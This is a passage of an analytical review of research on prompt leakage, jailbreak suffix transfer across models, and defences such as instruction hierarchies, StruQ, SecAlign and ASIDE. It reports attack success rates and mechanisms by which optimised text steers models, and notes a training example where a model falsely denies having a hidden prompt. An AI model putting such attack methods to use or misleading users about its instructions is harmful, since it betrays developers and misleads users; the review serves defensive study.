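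Across all the platforms, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked, with rates on individual platforms ranging from 81% to 93.5%. The platforms were the GPT Store, Poe, ByteDance's Coze and the agent-building services of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, but the paper doesn't identify which rate belongs to which. Of the leaking applications, 1.6%, or about 17, exposed access secrets such as passwords and keys.

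Since Poe is one of the six, at least 81% of the Poe applications in the survey leaked their prompts to public queries. Two years earlier, Hui and colleagues had recovered the full prompt from only 24% of their Poe applications with the best hand-written set. Part of the increase must come from the method, because Yang's team used varied queries, repeated them, and counted a consistent leak of the prompt's content even if the copy was imperfect. The applications may also have moved to newer models that follow a user's requests more readily. The survey data don't show how much each cause contributed, but the overall rate is already so high that an optimised query could improve on it only slightly.

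About 52% of the leaking applications had secrecy instructions, so such instructions often fail. To tell how much they help, we would need the same figure for the 136 applications that didn't leak. If nearly all of those had secrecy instructions, the instructions would be providing some protection.

The researchers reported the leaks to all six platforms, which all acknowledged them. Alibaba and Baidu classed the problem as a medium-severity vulnerability and paid bounties. The other four gave it no severity rating. OpenAI's public bounty policy excludes such problems on the grounds that they are not individual bugs that can be fixed directly.

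## Why do optimised queries often fail on other models?

Nearly all the research on transfer between models concerns jailbreaking and prompt injection rather than prompt extraction, and the first results made transfer look easy. Zou and colleagues used GCG to optimise texts on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models. They added the texts to 388 harmful requests and sent these to commercial chatbots whose internals they could not inspect. The table shows how often the chatbots complied:

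| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four texts | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, a request counts as a success if any of four texts worked, and the figures for PaLM 2 and Claude 2 in the paper's summary come from that row. An attacker who sends only one text should expect a much lower success rate. The fourth text was the other three joined together. Sent alone, it worked 79.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, which often replied with a question about what the request meant.

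Success also depended on the models used in the search. Adding Guanaco raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it slightly on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output. If so, attacks transfer best when the source model resembles the target.

A longer search can also make transfer worse. During the run on Vicuna and Guanaco, success on the commercial models rose for the first half and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models kept decreasing. The later changes to the query apparently exploited details of the source models that the commercial models didn't share. An attacker who keeps the query with the lowest loss may therefore discard one that would have transferred better.

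### The effect of preference training

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim on 13 open models. Six of these, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had undergone preference training, in which developers further train a model on judgements of which replies are better, partly to make it refuse harmful requests. The other seven, including Vicuna and Guanaco, had learned from example conversations but had no preference training.

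The researchers optimised three texts on each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou and colleagues had used. They used a classifier to judge whether the replies were harmful, whereas the original study had looked for refusal phrases. They also subtracted the success rate without the added text, so that a model's existing compliance would not inflate the attack's measured success.

Some optimised queries transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, neither of which is preference-trained. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models, the average gain was zero. Optimising on preference-trained models didn't help either. Queries optimised on the smaller Llama 2 chat model failed on the larger one, and vice versa.

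But many of these texts barely worked on the model they came from. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the average gain was 4 percentage points after up to 24 hours of optimisation. Two of the three texts produced no harmful replies, so the third must have worked on about three of the 25 requests. A text's failure on its own model is weak evidence of whether a successful one would transfer. Other teams have had better results on the smaller Llama 2 chat model, where Zou and colleagues' text worked on 84% of new requests. Meade and colleagues say only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable texts, not that none exist.

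Their best evidence about preference training comes from fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2, which had no chat training, on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting model refused almost as consistently as the chat model, giving harmful replies to 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with the chat model's 0%. Yet GCG texts began to work on it within the first few rounds of the search. A model can evidently learn when to refuse without learning to resist an optimised text. The chat model's training probably also involved much more data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to preference training.

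Preference training doesn't always prevent transfer. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, optimised GCG texts on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the texts worked 85.7% of the time on Vicuna and 25.3% on GPT-3.5. The figures were almost the same with Mistral-7B as the source (88.2% and 24.6%), so the target mattered much more than the source in this experiment.

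### A newer test on software agents

The newest measurements come from research on prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and succeeds if the agent carries it out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested such attacks on agents that read emails, manage calendars and make payments. It used GCG with the small open model Qwen3-4B to optimise 15 tokens before the instruction and 15 after it.

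The researchers then tried the same texts on seven other models. They optimised some texts for a single task and others, which they call universal, for many tasks at once:

| Model | Single-task text | Universal text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
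| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

On other models in the Qwen family, single-task texts kept 35% to 40% of their source-model success rate, and universal texts kept 47% to 76%. The source rates are high because the test used only 20 combinations of task and attack on which the texts had already worked. Over all 80 combinations, the texts succeeded only 23.0% and 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B. Some of the earlier successes were luck, so selecting for them slightly favours the source model, and the true loss in transfer may be slightly smaller than the table suggests.

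Universal texts lost less of their effect when transferred to other models, perhaps because a text that has to work on many tasks can't depend as much on the details of one. PLeak's queries may benefit in the same way, since each is optimised on many shadow prompts. But Hofer and colleagues used only one source model, and note that optimising on several together might improve transfer to other model families.

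Size alone can't explain the failures on GPT-5 and Claude, because the texts still worked fairly often on the largest Qwen models, which are almost 60 times the size of the source. GPT-5 also resisted TAP, an attack that needs no transfer because one language model writes injections and revises them after seeing the target's own replies. TAP succeeded 44.6% of the time on Qwen3-4B but only 4.5% on GPT-5, which often asked for more details instead of acting on the injected instruction. Much of what looks like a failure to transfer may therefore be GPT-5's general resistance to injection.

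Poor transfer also affects attacks that aren't strings of odd tokens. Hofer and colleagues cite a public competition in which 95 attacks succeeded against Qwen but failed on every closed model. The gradient may not be the cause, since a version of GCG that picked replacement tokens at random did about as well on Qwen3-4B as the standard version (about 33% against 25%). But the transfer test covered only texts from the standard version.

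### Pushing a model away from refusal

Why does a text that works on one model fail on another? For jailbreaks, part of the answer seems to lie in how the models represent harmful requests. As a model reads a request, each of its layers turns every token into a vector of numbers, called its activations. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, averaged these vectors over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction:

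v = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

Earlier work had found that adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. A successful jailbreak should therefore move the activations away from v. Ball and colleagues measure this movement as

push = a · v − a′ · v

where a is the activation vector for the request alone and a′ is the vector after the attacker adds the optimised text. They also measure the orthogonal shift, which is how far the text moves the activations at right angles to v.

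Suppose v is (1, 0) and a harmful request gives the vector (3, 1). If adding a text changes the vector to (1, 2), the push is 3 − 1 = 2 and the orthogonal shift is 1. Another text might change (3, 1) to (3, 4). That is a larger movement, but its push is zero, so the model would probably still refuse.

The researchers generated 10,000 GCG texts for each of four models and tried each text on requests they hadn't optimised it for. A larger push made success more likely on all four models, and on three of them it was the strongest predictor of success. How similar the new request was to the original mattered much less.

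Transfer was tested between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 (1B parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (3B). Queries optimised on Llama worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's worked on Llama. From Llama to Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. In the other direction, none of the measures predicted success, probably because there were too few successes to analyse.

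Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as more aligned than Qwen 2.5, meaning that it is harder to jailbreak. A text optimised on a harder model may also work on an easier one, but a text optimised on an easy model may stop improving before it is strong enough for a harder one. This fits Wang and Qi's high success rate from Llama 2 to Vicuna. Sorting models by whether they are preference-trained is too crude to capture this difference in resistance, because Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 both are.

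The researchers also changed GCG's loss to favour texts with a larger push, and success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. When they rewarded the orthogonal shift instead, success rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. These gains are some evidence that the two movements help cause success, but the researchers picked the best of six settings in each case and tested the texts only on the model used to optimise them.

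### Attention and shared representations

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how optimised text takes effect in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. A model uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens into later ones. Just before the reply, the software inserts a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's. In successful jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2B, the optimised text supplied an unusually large share of the information reaching these tokens, while the harmful request supplied very little.

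When the researchers blocked attention from the optimised text to the fixed tokens, nearly all of the successful attacks failed. When they copied the attention outputs at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. An attack's success therefore depends heavily on a few positions in the input.

The texts that worked on more requests also tended to dominate these positions more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 at one of the model's later layers. Adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards this kind of attention raised the average share of harmful requests on which a text worked from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 and from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2.

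Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how well a text generalises to other requests on the same model, not to other models. But their result suggests a reason for poor transfer. Different model families use different fixed tokens before the reply, so a text that dominates those positions in Gemma may have little influence on the corresponding ones in Llama. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

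In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) compared whole models instead of individual texts by giving 20 open models the same harmful prompts and measuring how similarly pairs of models arranged them internally. A pair scores close to 1 if prompts that one model represents as alike are also alike in the other, and close to 0 if the two arrangements have little in common.

Within a model family, this similarity correlated strongly with transfer (0.91). Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have slightly less transfer. The paper attributes transfer to shared internal structure, but the negative correlation fits that explanation badly. Perhaps differences in how well the target models refuse outweigh any effect of similarity when the models come from different developers.

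Wertheizer and colleagues also found that transfer between families can be common among older open models, even though the rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were below 2%. Texts optimised on 19 other models jailbroke Mistral-7B 36% of the time.

### Tokenizers, chat formats and position

An optimised query can also fail because the target model receives different tokens from the ones the optimiser chose. The attacker can only send text, and the target's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may divide it differently. For example, "Marlow" might be a single token in one model and "Mar" plus "low" in another. This hardly changes the effect of an ordinary sentence, but a string that works because of its exact tokens may stop working.

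An optimised query can fail even on the source model, because its tokens may change when they are converted to text and back. Hofer and colleagues discarded any candidate whose tokens changed. But they checked only with the source model's tokenizer, and another model's tokenizer may still split the text differently.

Different tokenizers also make it harder to optimise a query on several models at once. GCG adds up the gradients for each possible replacement token across the models, which is simple only if they all have the same list of tokens. Still, Zou and colleagues' texts transferred to models with quite different tokenizers, so a mismatch doesn't always make an attack fail.

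The chat format can also matter. Each model family has its own special markers that separate the system prompt, the user's message and the reply. The Qwen models share a format and a tokenizer, which may help explain why texts transferred between them. But Meade and colleagues found no transfer between the two Llama 2 chat models, which also share both, so a common format isn't enough for texts to transfer.

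The position of the optimised text also affects the result. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) compared placing the text before and after the harmful request and found neither position consistently better. Trying each text in both positions increased transfer by up to 49% for some pairs of models, though some of this gain must come from having two attempts instead of one.

In prompt extraction, the query is usually the whole user message, so there is no request to put it before or after. The application can still change the query's position, for example by adding a reminder after every message. If Basil's developer did this, the reminder would come between the reply and a query optimised to come immediately before it.

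### What carries over to prompt extraction

The explanations based on tokenizers, chat formats and overfitting should apply to any optimised text, including an adversarial query. The refusal direction is less certain to matter, because researchers calculate it from requests for harmful content, and a request to repeat earlier text may not activate it.

The findings on attention may not fully apply to prompt extraction either. A jailbreak can succeed even if the model barely attends to the original request at the tokens just before the reply, but a model can't copy a system prompt without drawing on it. A query that suppressed attention to all the earlier text would therefore fail, unless the model attended to the system prompt again once it had started to reply.

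Preference training doesn't always protect a system prompt. Geiping and colleagues' best query worked well on the preference-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat. Wang and Qi used a similar set-up, with an instruction not to leak, and tested their queries on system prompts left out of the search. With GCG's usual loss, the replies contained 85% of the hidden prompts' tokens on average. A loss that gives more weight to the least probable tokens raised this to 92%. Neither experiment tested whether the queries transfer to other models.

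The main evidence for transfer in prompt extraction is still PLeak's success rate of 63% to 100% when queries optimised on one model were used on another. The rate may be this high because most of the models tested had little or no training in refusal, though this is an inference, not a finding of Hui and colleagues. Of the five models, only Llama 2 exists in a preference-trained version. Language models readily copy earlier text, so a query that triggers copying in one of these models may easily do so in another. If a model has learned to keep its instructions private, the query would also have to overcome the model's tendency to refuse.

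If Nie and colleagues' rerun of PLeak was a fair test, this could also explain PLeak's poor results on Llama 3.1. The model still revealed its prompt in response to hand-written queries, so it may have refused only messages that looked suspicious, or the optimised strings may have been meaningless to it.

An experiment could separate these explanations by starting with one open model that has had no chat training and making four versions of it:

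- Version A learns to follow instructions from example conversations.
- Version B is version A with preference training to refuse harmful requests.
- Version C is version A with preference training to refuse requests for its system prompt.
- Version D learns from the same conversations as version A but uses a different chat format.

The researchers would optimise PLeak queries on a separate source model, starting from random tokens, and send them to all four versions with the same hidden prompts. They would also optimise queries directly on each version, to check whether the original queries failed because they didn't transfer or because the version resists every attack. They would use hand-written queries to test whether each version still copies its prompt when asked in plain English. With 100 hidden prompts per version, a fall in the success rate from 80% to 50% would be very unlikely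 to be due to chance.

If the inference is right, the queries should transfer well to version A and much less well to version C. If they also transferred poorly to version B, that would mean general refusal training protects system prompts even without specific training to keep them secret. If they instead transferred poorly mainly to version D, the chat format would be the better explanation, and attackers might overcome the problem by optimising on several formats at once.

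## What do the leaks show about the separation of instructions from data?

Researchers often explain prompt leaks by saying that language models can't separate instructions from data. On this view, the system prompt is an instruction and the user's message is data, so a model that obeys a message asking for the system prompt has confused the two. This explains leaks from a translation tool well, because the tool should translate whatever text it receives. It works less well for a chatbot like Basil, whose job is to do what customers ask. A customer's request for the prompt is a real instruction, so the question is whether Basil should have refused it.

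### One sequence of tokens

Basil's model receives the developer's text and the customer's text as one sequence of tokens, separated only by the chat format's special markers. The word "never" has the same embedding whoever wrote it, so the model can tell who wrote it only from its position among the markers.

The model learns what the markers mean from examples, and the markers don't force it to do anything. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that this learning happens even when nobody plans it. In most training conversations the replies follow the system prompt, so the model learns to give that text more weight. This habit can fail on an unusual message, which may be why the markers in Llama-2-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not stop Zhang and colleagues' hand-written queries.

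Databases once had a similar problem. If a website pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could hide their own command in that text. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) notes that programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. An ordinary language model has no separate input for data.

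### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. They treat a model g as a function with one input for instructions and another for data. A test consists of a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is an extra instruction unrelated to the task. They put the probe with the data, then with the instructions, and compare the replies:

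separation(g) = average of D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))

D measures how much two distributions of replies differ, and the score is the average of D over many tests. A model that just joined its two inputs would read the same text both times, s followed by x and d, so it would score 0. A model that never obeyed anything in the data would usually reply very differently in the two cases and score high.

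Calculating D would require the probability of every possible reply, so the researchers look for a telltale word instead, which they call a witness. In one test, the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The witness is "murder". If that word appears in the reply, the model has answered the question about crows, which it should only do when the question is among its instructions. The practical score is

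separation score = probes answered among the instructions but not in the data ÷ probes answered among the instructions

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they appear in its instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they appear in the data. Its separation score is the share of those 80 that it doesn't answer in the data, which is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The researchers also report a utility score, the share of all probes that the model answers when they appear in its instructions, which here is 80%.

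The researchers ran 9,160 tests on nine models from 2023 and 2024, with instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message. The table shows six of the models. The "best prompt" told the model which text was data and, for GPT-4, never to follow instructions in it. They could fine-tune only the open models.

| Model | Separation, plain set-up | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, plain set-up | Utility, fine-tuned |
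|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | – | 83.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | – | 79.2% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 69.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 30.1% |

In the plain set-up, GPT-4 followed about four out of five probes in the user's message. It was worse than GPT-3.5 at separating instructions from data, and Llama 3 was worse than Llama 2. The researchers suggest that more capable models can more easily do two tasks in one reply. GPT-4 did this in the example, giving the sentiment and then the word for a group of crows.

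Fine-tuning raised separation to about 95% on the open models, but their average utility fell from 68% to 50%. The researchers also used a gradient search, similar to those that find adversarial queries, to look for up to 20 extra tokens that would improve separation. This raised the average separation score only from 37.5% to 44.7%.

GPT-4's score rose from 21% to 95% with a better prompt, which shows how much the score depends on the model's instructions. Developers train chat models to answer users' questions, so it is reasonable for a model to answer a question about crows in a user's message. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that the system prompt and the user's message are only stand-ins for instructions and data, and they warn that GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it was used to help write the tests. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4 still followed hundreds of probes despite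 explicit instructions to ignore them.

### Is a leak a failure of separation?

A leaking query can serve as a probe, with a phrase from the system prompt as the witness. The application's purpose determines what the probe reveals about the model.

Suppose a publisher runs a translation tool whose system prompt contains an instruction to translate the user's text into Spanish and a list of preferred spellings. Someone submits a sentence asking the tool to repeat its instructions. The correct output is that sentence in Spanish. If the tool prints its spelling list instead, it has followed text that it should have translated. This is a failure to separate instructions from data, even if the list isn't secret.

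Now suppose a customer sends the same sentence to Basil. Customers' messages are meant to be instructions, such as a request for a cabbage recipe or for a shorter version of it. A chatbot that treated them all as data couldn't do its job. So if Basil prints its prompt, it hasn't treated data as an instruction.

Basil's prompt doesn't ask for secrecy, so the request doesn't conflict with it. If the developer had added a rule against revealing the prompt, printing the prompt would put the customer's instruction above the developer's, which is a failure of priority. About half of the leaking applications in Yang and colleagues' survey had such a rule, and in the rest the model broke no written rule about secrecy.

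A prompt can leak even if the model perfectly separates instructions from data and prioritises instructions correctly. Someone who asks Basil for 20 recipes may notice that none has more than eight ingredients, which suggests that the prompt sets a limit. Output inversion uses clues like this to reconstruct the prompt, so keeping a prompt confidential is harder than refusing to repeat it.

Apart from the role descriptions, the prompts in Hui and colleagues' laboratory tests set fixed tasks, such as judging film reviews. User text is data in these applications, so the leaks were failures of separation. They are less surprising on OPT and GPT-J, which were not trained to treat instructions and user text differently. The role descriptions are for chatbots, as are many of the prompts on Poe and in the GPT Store, so leaks from those applications are weak evidence about separation.

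Many leaking queries seem to differ from typical prompt injections. Yang and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a model trained to detect injections, on their collection of 600 leaking queries, and it flagged 38.3% of them. DataSentinel is designed to detect text meant to divert an application from its task, and many leaking queries contain no such text. One that it missed politely asked whether the model could read back what it had seen.

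The collection also included attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions, which may account for some of the attacks DataSentinel caught, but Yang and colleagues give no breakdown by type. A detector can also miss a query just because its wording differs from the training examples. The result shows that this detector isn't reliable against leaks, but it is weaker evidence that leaks and injections differ in kind.

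### Where the attention goes

When a developer adds a secrecy rule and a user asks for the prompt, the model has two conflicting instructions. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues published a study of what happens inside the model during this conflict. They combined 10 system prompts, 200 leaking queries and 100 secrecy rules into 200,000 cases for each of three models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply revealed the prompt or clearly refused.

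The researchers measured how much attention the tokens of the reply gave to the rule and to the query in the model's last layer. They call the result the defence attention ratio:

DAR = A_rule ÷ (A_rule + A_query)

A_rule and A_query are the average attention per token, so a ratio of 0.5 means the two texts get equal attention per token. On all three models, the ratio tended to be lower in successful attacks than in failed ones. Yang and colleagues call this "attention drift", although the difference already exists at the first token of the reply.

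They then compared the query's tokens with the rule's at four stages of the attention calculation in successful attacks:

1. Hidden states are the tokens' activations. There was almost no gap between the query and the rule.
2. Keys are vectors that the model calculates from the hidden states. A small gap appeared in the query's favour.
3. Logits are scores for how well each key matches what the model is looking for as it writes the next token. Here the gap became clear, though the researchers counted only logits of zero or more.
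4. Attention weights are the shares of attention that a function called softmax calculates from the logits. The gap was by far the largest at this stage.

Softmax raises the number e, about 2.72, to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. A token whose logit is higher by 1 therefore gets 2.72 times as much attention. In this invented example, the query and the rule have ten tokens each:

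| Text | Logits | Sum of exponentials | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Two at 2, eight at −4 | 14.9 | 84% |
| Secrecy rule | One at 1, nine at −4 | 2.9 | 16% |

The tokens at −4 add very little, because e⁻⁴ is only 0.018. The query has one more high-scoring token than the rule, and its high scores are 1 point higher. The query therefore gets over five times as much attention as the rule, for a DAR of 0.16.

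The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured in the logits were much smaller. They derive an approximate formula for the effect, which for texts of equal length is

attention on query ÷ attention on rule ≈ (ρ_query ÷ ρ_rule) × e^(μ_query − μ_rule)

where ρ is the share of a text's tokens with logits of zero or more, and μ is the average of those logits. In successful attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, ρ was 1.537% for the query and 1.388% for the rule, and μ was 0.335 and 0.242. The formula then gives 1.11 × 1.10, or about 1.22. The corresponding figures are 1.19 for Llama 3.1 and 1.64 for Mistral.

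By this formula, the query gets only about 20% more attention than the rule on the Llama models. The real gap may be larger, because an average doesn't show the few highest logits, which softmax weights most heavily. The formula also ignores all the negative logits, which is safe only if they are far below zero. On Llama-2-7B-Chat more than 98% of the logits were negative, and if they were all around −3.8, they would together count for as much as the positive ones. These averages don't show that softmax turned a small lead into a big one here, though it can do so.

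The pattern also doesn't show that attention causes the leaks. A model has to use a query's wording to comply with it, so the extra attention may be a result of complying. The last layer is a late place to measure attention, since the earlier layers have already done most of the processing. Attention weights can also mislead because the model multiplies each one by the token's value vector, so a token with a high weight may contribute little if its value is small. The ratio leaves out attention on the rest of the system prompt, which is the text that the model has to copy.

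The 200,000 cases reuse the same 200 queries, so they are less varied than 200,000 separate queries would be. Wordings that attract attention but succeed for another reason would produce the same pattern.

A better test would change only the attention, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did when they blocked attention to jailbreak texts. Yang and colleagues' defence, AREA, provides some indirect evidence, because part of its training increases attention to the secrecy rule, and the model leaked more without that part. But it leaked even more when the researchers left out the part that taught it to refuse leaking queries. Even if attention is the cause, Yang and colleagues studied two conflicting instructions, so their results are better evidence about how models prioritise instructions than about how they separate instructions from data.

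### Teaching a model whose instructions come first

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) treats leaks as a problem of priority. Its method, developed at OpenAI, ranks the system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above text from tools such as web search. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should agree to speak Spanish if a user asks, but not to sell a car for a dollar.

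The training examples distinguish between fixed tasks and open-ended assistants. In a fixed task such as translation, the researchers argue, no instruction in the user's text is legitimate, so the model learns to treat all of it as data. In an open-ended assistant, the model learns to follow the instructions that fit and to ignore or refuse the rest.

The model learns from a separate set of examples to refuse explicit requests for its system prompt but to answer simple questions about it, such as whether the model has a web browser. In some examples, it learns to respond as if it couldn't see the prompt. When a user asks for the first message of the chat, for instance, it replies that the user's request is the first message. That reply is false, and it could mislead a user who only wants to know whether a hidden prompt exists.

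A ranking alone can't explain why Basil should refuse to show its prompt, because the request doesn't conflict with anything the developer wrote. OpenAI's training avoids this problem by treating every explicit request for the system prompt as a conflict, which in effect adds a general rule of confidentiality to the ranking.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had similar training without them. They report a 63% improvement in defence against prompt extraction. The attacks came from players of an online game, and a reply counted as a leak if it contained more than half of the words in the system prompt. The model also became better at protecting passwords, although the training data had no examples of password theft.

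However, it also refused more of the harmless questions about its system prompt. These are hard to distinguish from extraction attempts, because a question about Basil's ingredient limit could come from a curious cook or from someone piecing the prompt together.

These extraction tests used no optimised queries, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still work. Later results fit that expectation. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI built the hierarchy into GPT-4o mini. When Nie and colleagues attacked six models, hand-written queries did worst on GPT-4o mini, scoring 0.31 for similarity to the true prompt, compared with 0.45 to 0.71 on the others. But queries from LeakAgent, their trained attack model, scored 0.64 on GPT-4o mini. The six models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hierarchy helped.

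Researchers have since added more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level hierarchy and a training method that accounts for how serious each violation is.

### Giving data its own channel

Chen and colleagues' StruQ imitates the solution for databases by having the software take the developer's prompt and the data separately. The software marks each part with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't fake a boundary. The researchers then fine-tune the model on ordinary examples mixed with examples that have an extra instruction hidden in the data and a target reply that doesn't follow it.

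Tests of StruQ on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B used attacks designed to make the model print a chosen word. Hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time against StruQ, though some had succeeded 96% of the time without it. GCG still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral, down from 97% and 99%. So the software can reliably mark where the data begins, but an optimised text can still make the model follow instructions that come after the marker.

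*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the reserved markers but changes the training. The model learns from examples containing a hidden instruction to prefer a reply that follows the developer's instruction over one that follows the hidden one. Software can produce these examples by joining existing texts, with no human judgements. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign reduced the success of GCG to nearly zero, but presents stronger attacks, tailored to the model's architecture, that break defences of this type. The best AI-designed search in *Claudini* also defeated a SecAlign model.

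All of these results are for prompt injection. Nie and colleagues tested both defences against leaks. With StruQ, the similarity between the true prompts and what hand-written queries extracted fell only from 0.569 to 0.501. SecAlign did much better. The table compares it with an undefended model and with one that Nie and colleagues had trained to refuse LeakAgent's queries:

| Attack | Undefended (Llama 3.1 8B) | SecAlign (Llama 3 8B) | Trained to refuse leaking queries (Llama 3.1 8B) |
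|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.127 |
| PROMPTFUZZ | 0.252 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| ReAct-Leak (a model revises the queries) | 0.615 | 0.092 | 0.155 |
| LeakAgent | 0.718 | 0.085 | 0.063 |

SecAlign kept the scores of all four attacks below 0.1. PLeak's low score is weak evidence for the defence because the attack had barely worked on the undefended model, but the scores for ReAct-Leak and LeakAgent fell by a large amount. The undefended model was a slightly newer version of Llama than the one used with SecAlign, though that is unlikely to explain such large drops.

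SecAlign's protection reduced accuracy on tests of sentiment, reading and mathematics more than refusal training did, and the model sometimes failed to follow legitimate instructions. This failure may explain some of its resistance to leaks, since a model that follows fewer instructions will also follow fewer requests for its prompt.

The refusal-trained model had learned only to refuse a certain kind of request, and nothing about channels. It resisted the attacks about as well as SecAlign did, so a model doesn't need to separate instructions from data to protect its prompt from these attacks.

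StruQ and SecAlign also assume that someone has decided which text is data. If Basil's software put customers' messages in the data channel, a well-trained model would ignore requests for its prompt, but it would also ignore requests for recipes. Chen and colleagues say that StruQ isn't suitable for chatbots because users are unlikely to want to label which parts of their messages are instructions.

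### Separation inside the embeddings

StruQ and SecAlign still give each ordinary token the same embedding in both channels. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change this. Their method divides the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

If the embedding of "repeat" in an instruction began with (3, 1), its embedding in the data would begin with (−1, 3). The rotated vector has the same length but is at right angles to the original, so the model gets a signal of the token's role before its first layer. An attacker can't prevent the rotation by changing the wording, because the software applies it to everything labelled as data.

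The researchers fine-tuned six models with and without the rotation, using ordinary instructions and no examples of attacks. The rotation raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. Mistral 7B gained the most, but its utility score fell from 45% to 25%.

To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers took a trained ASIDE model and removed the rotation from the hidden instructions only. The model then followed almost twice as many of them, although the text was the same. Unlike the attention ratios, this is direct evidence that the rotation makes the model follow fewer hidden instructions, because the researchers changed nothing else.

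They also tested whether the models could keep a secret. The system prompt contained a password and an order never to reveal it, and 140 attacks tried to extract it, with the software labelling every attack as data. The table shows four of the models:

| Model | Separation, without → with rotation | Password leaks, without → with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% → 81.0% | 44.3% → 48.9% |
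| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% → 80.9% | 63.1% → 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% → 64.1% | 65.4% → 46.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% → 71.4% | 50.5% → 42.6% |

Averaged over the six models, the rotation reduced password leaks by 9.4 percentage points, from about 56% to 47%. Better separation seems to help, but nearly half the attacks still worked. Llama 2 7B leaked slightly more with the rotation, and Llama 2 13B leaked more often than Qwen2.5 7B despite a much higher separation score. None of the six models had safety training, so combining it with the rotation might reduce leaks further.

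ASIDE also requires every token to be labelled as instruction or data before the model processes it. That is easy in an email program, where the user's request is an instruction and the emails are data. Zverev and colleagues leave general chatbots for later work. If a customer pastes in a recipe and asks Basil to make it vegetarian, the message contains both an instruction and data, and the software would have to find the boundary between them.

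## Which defences hold against optimised queries?

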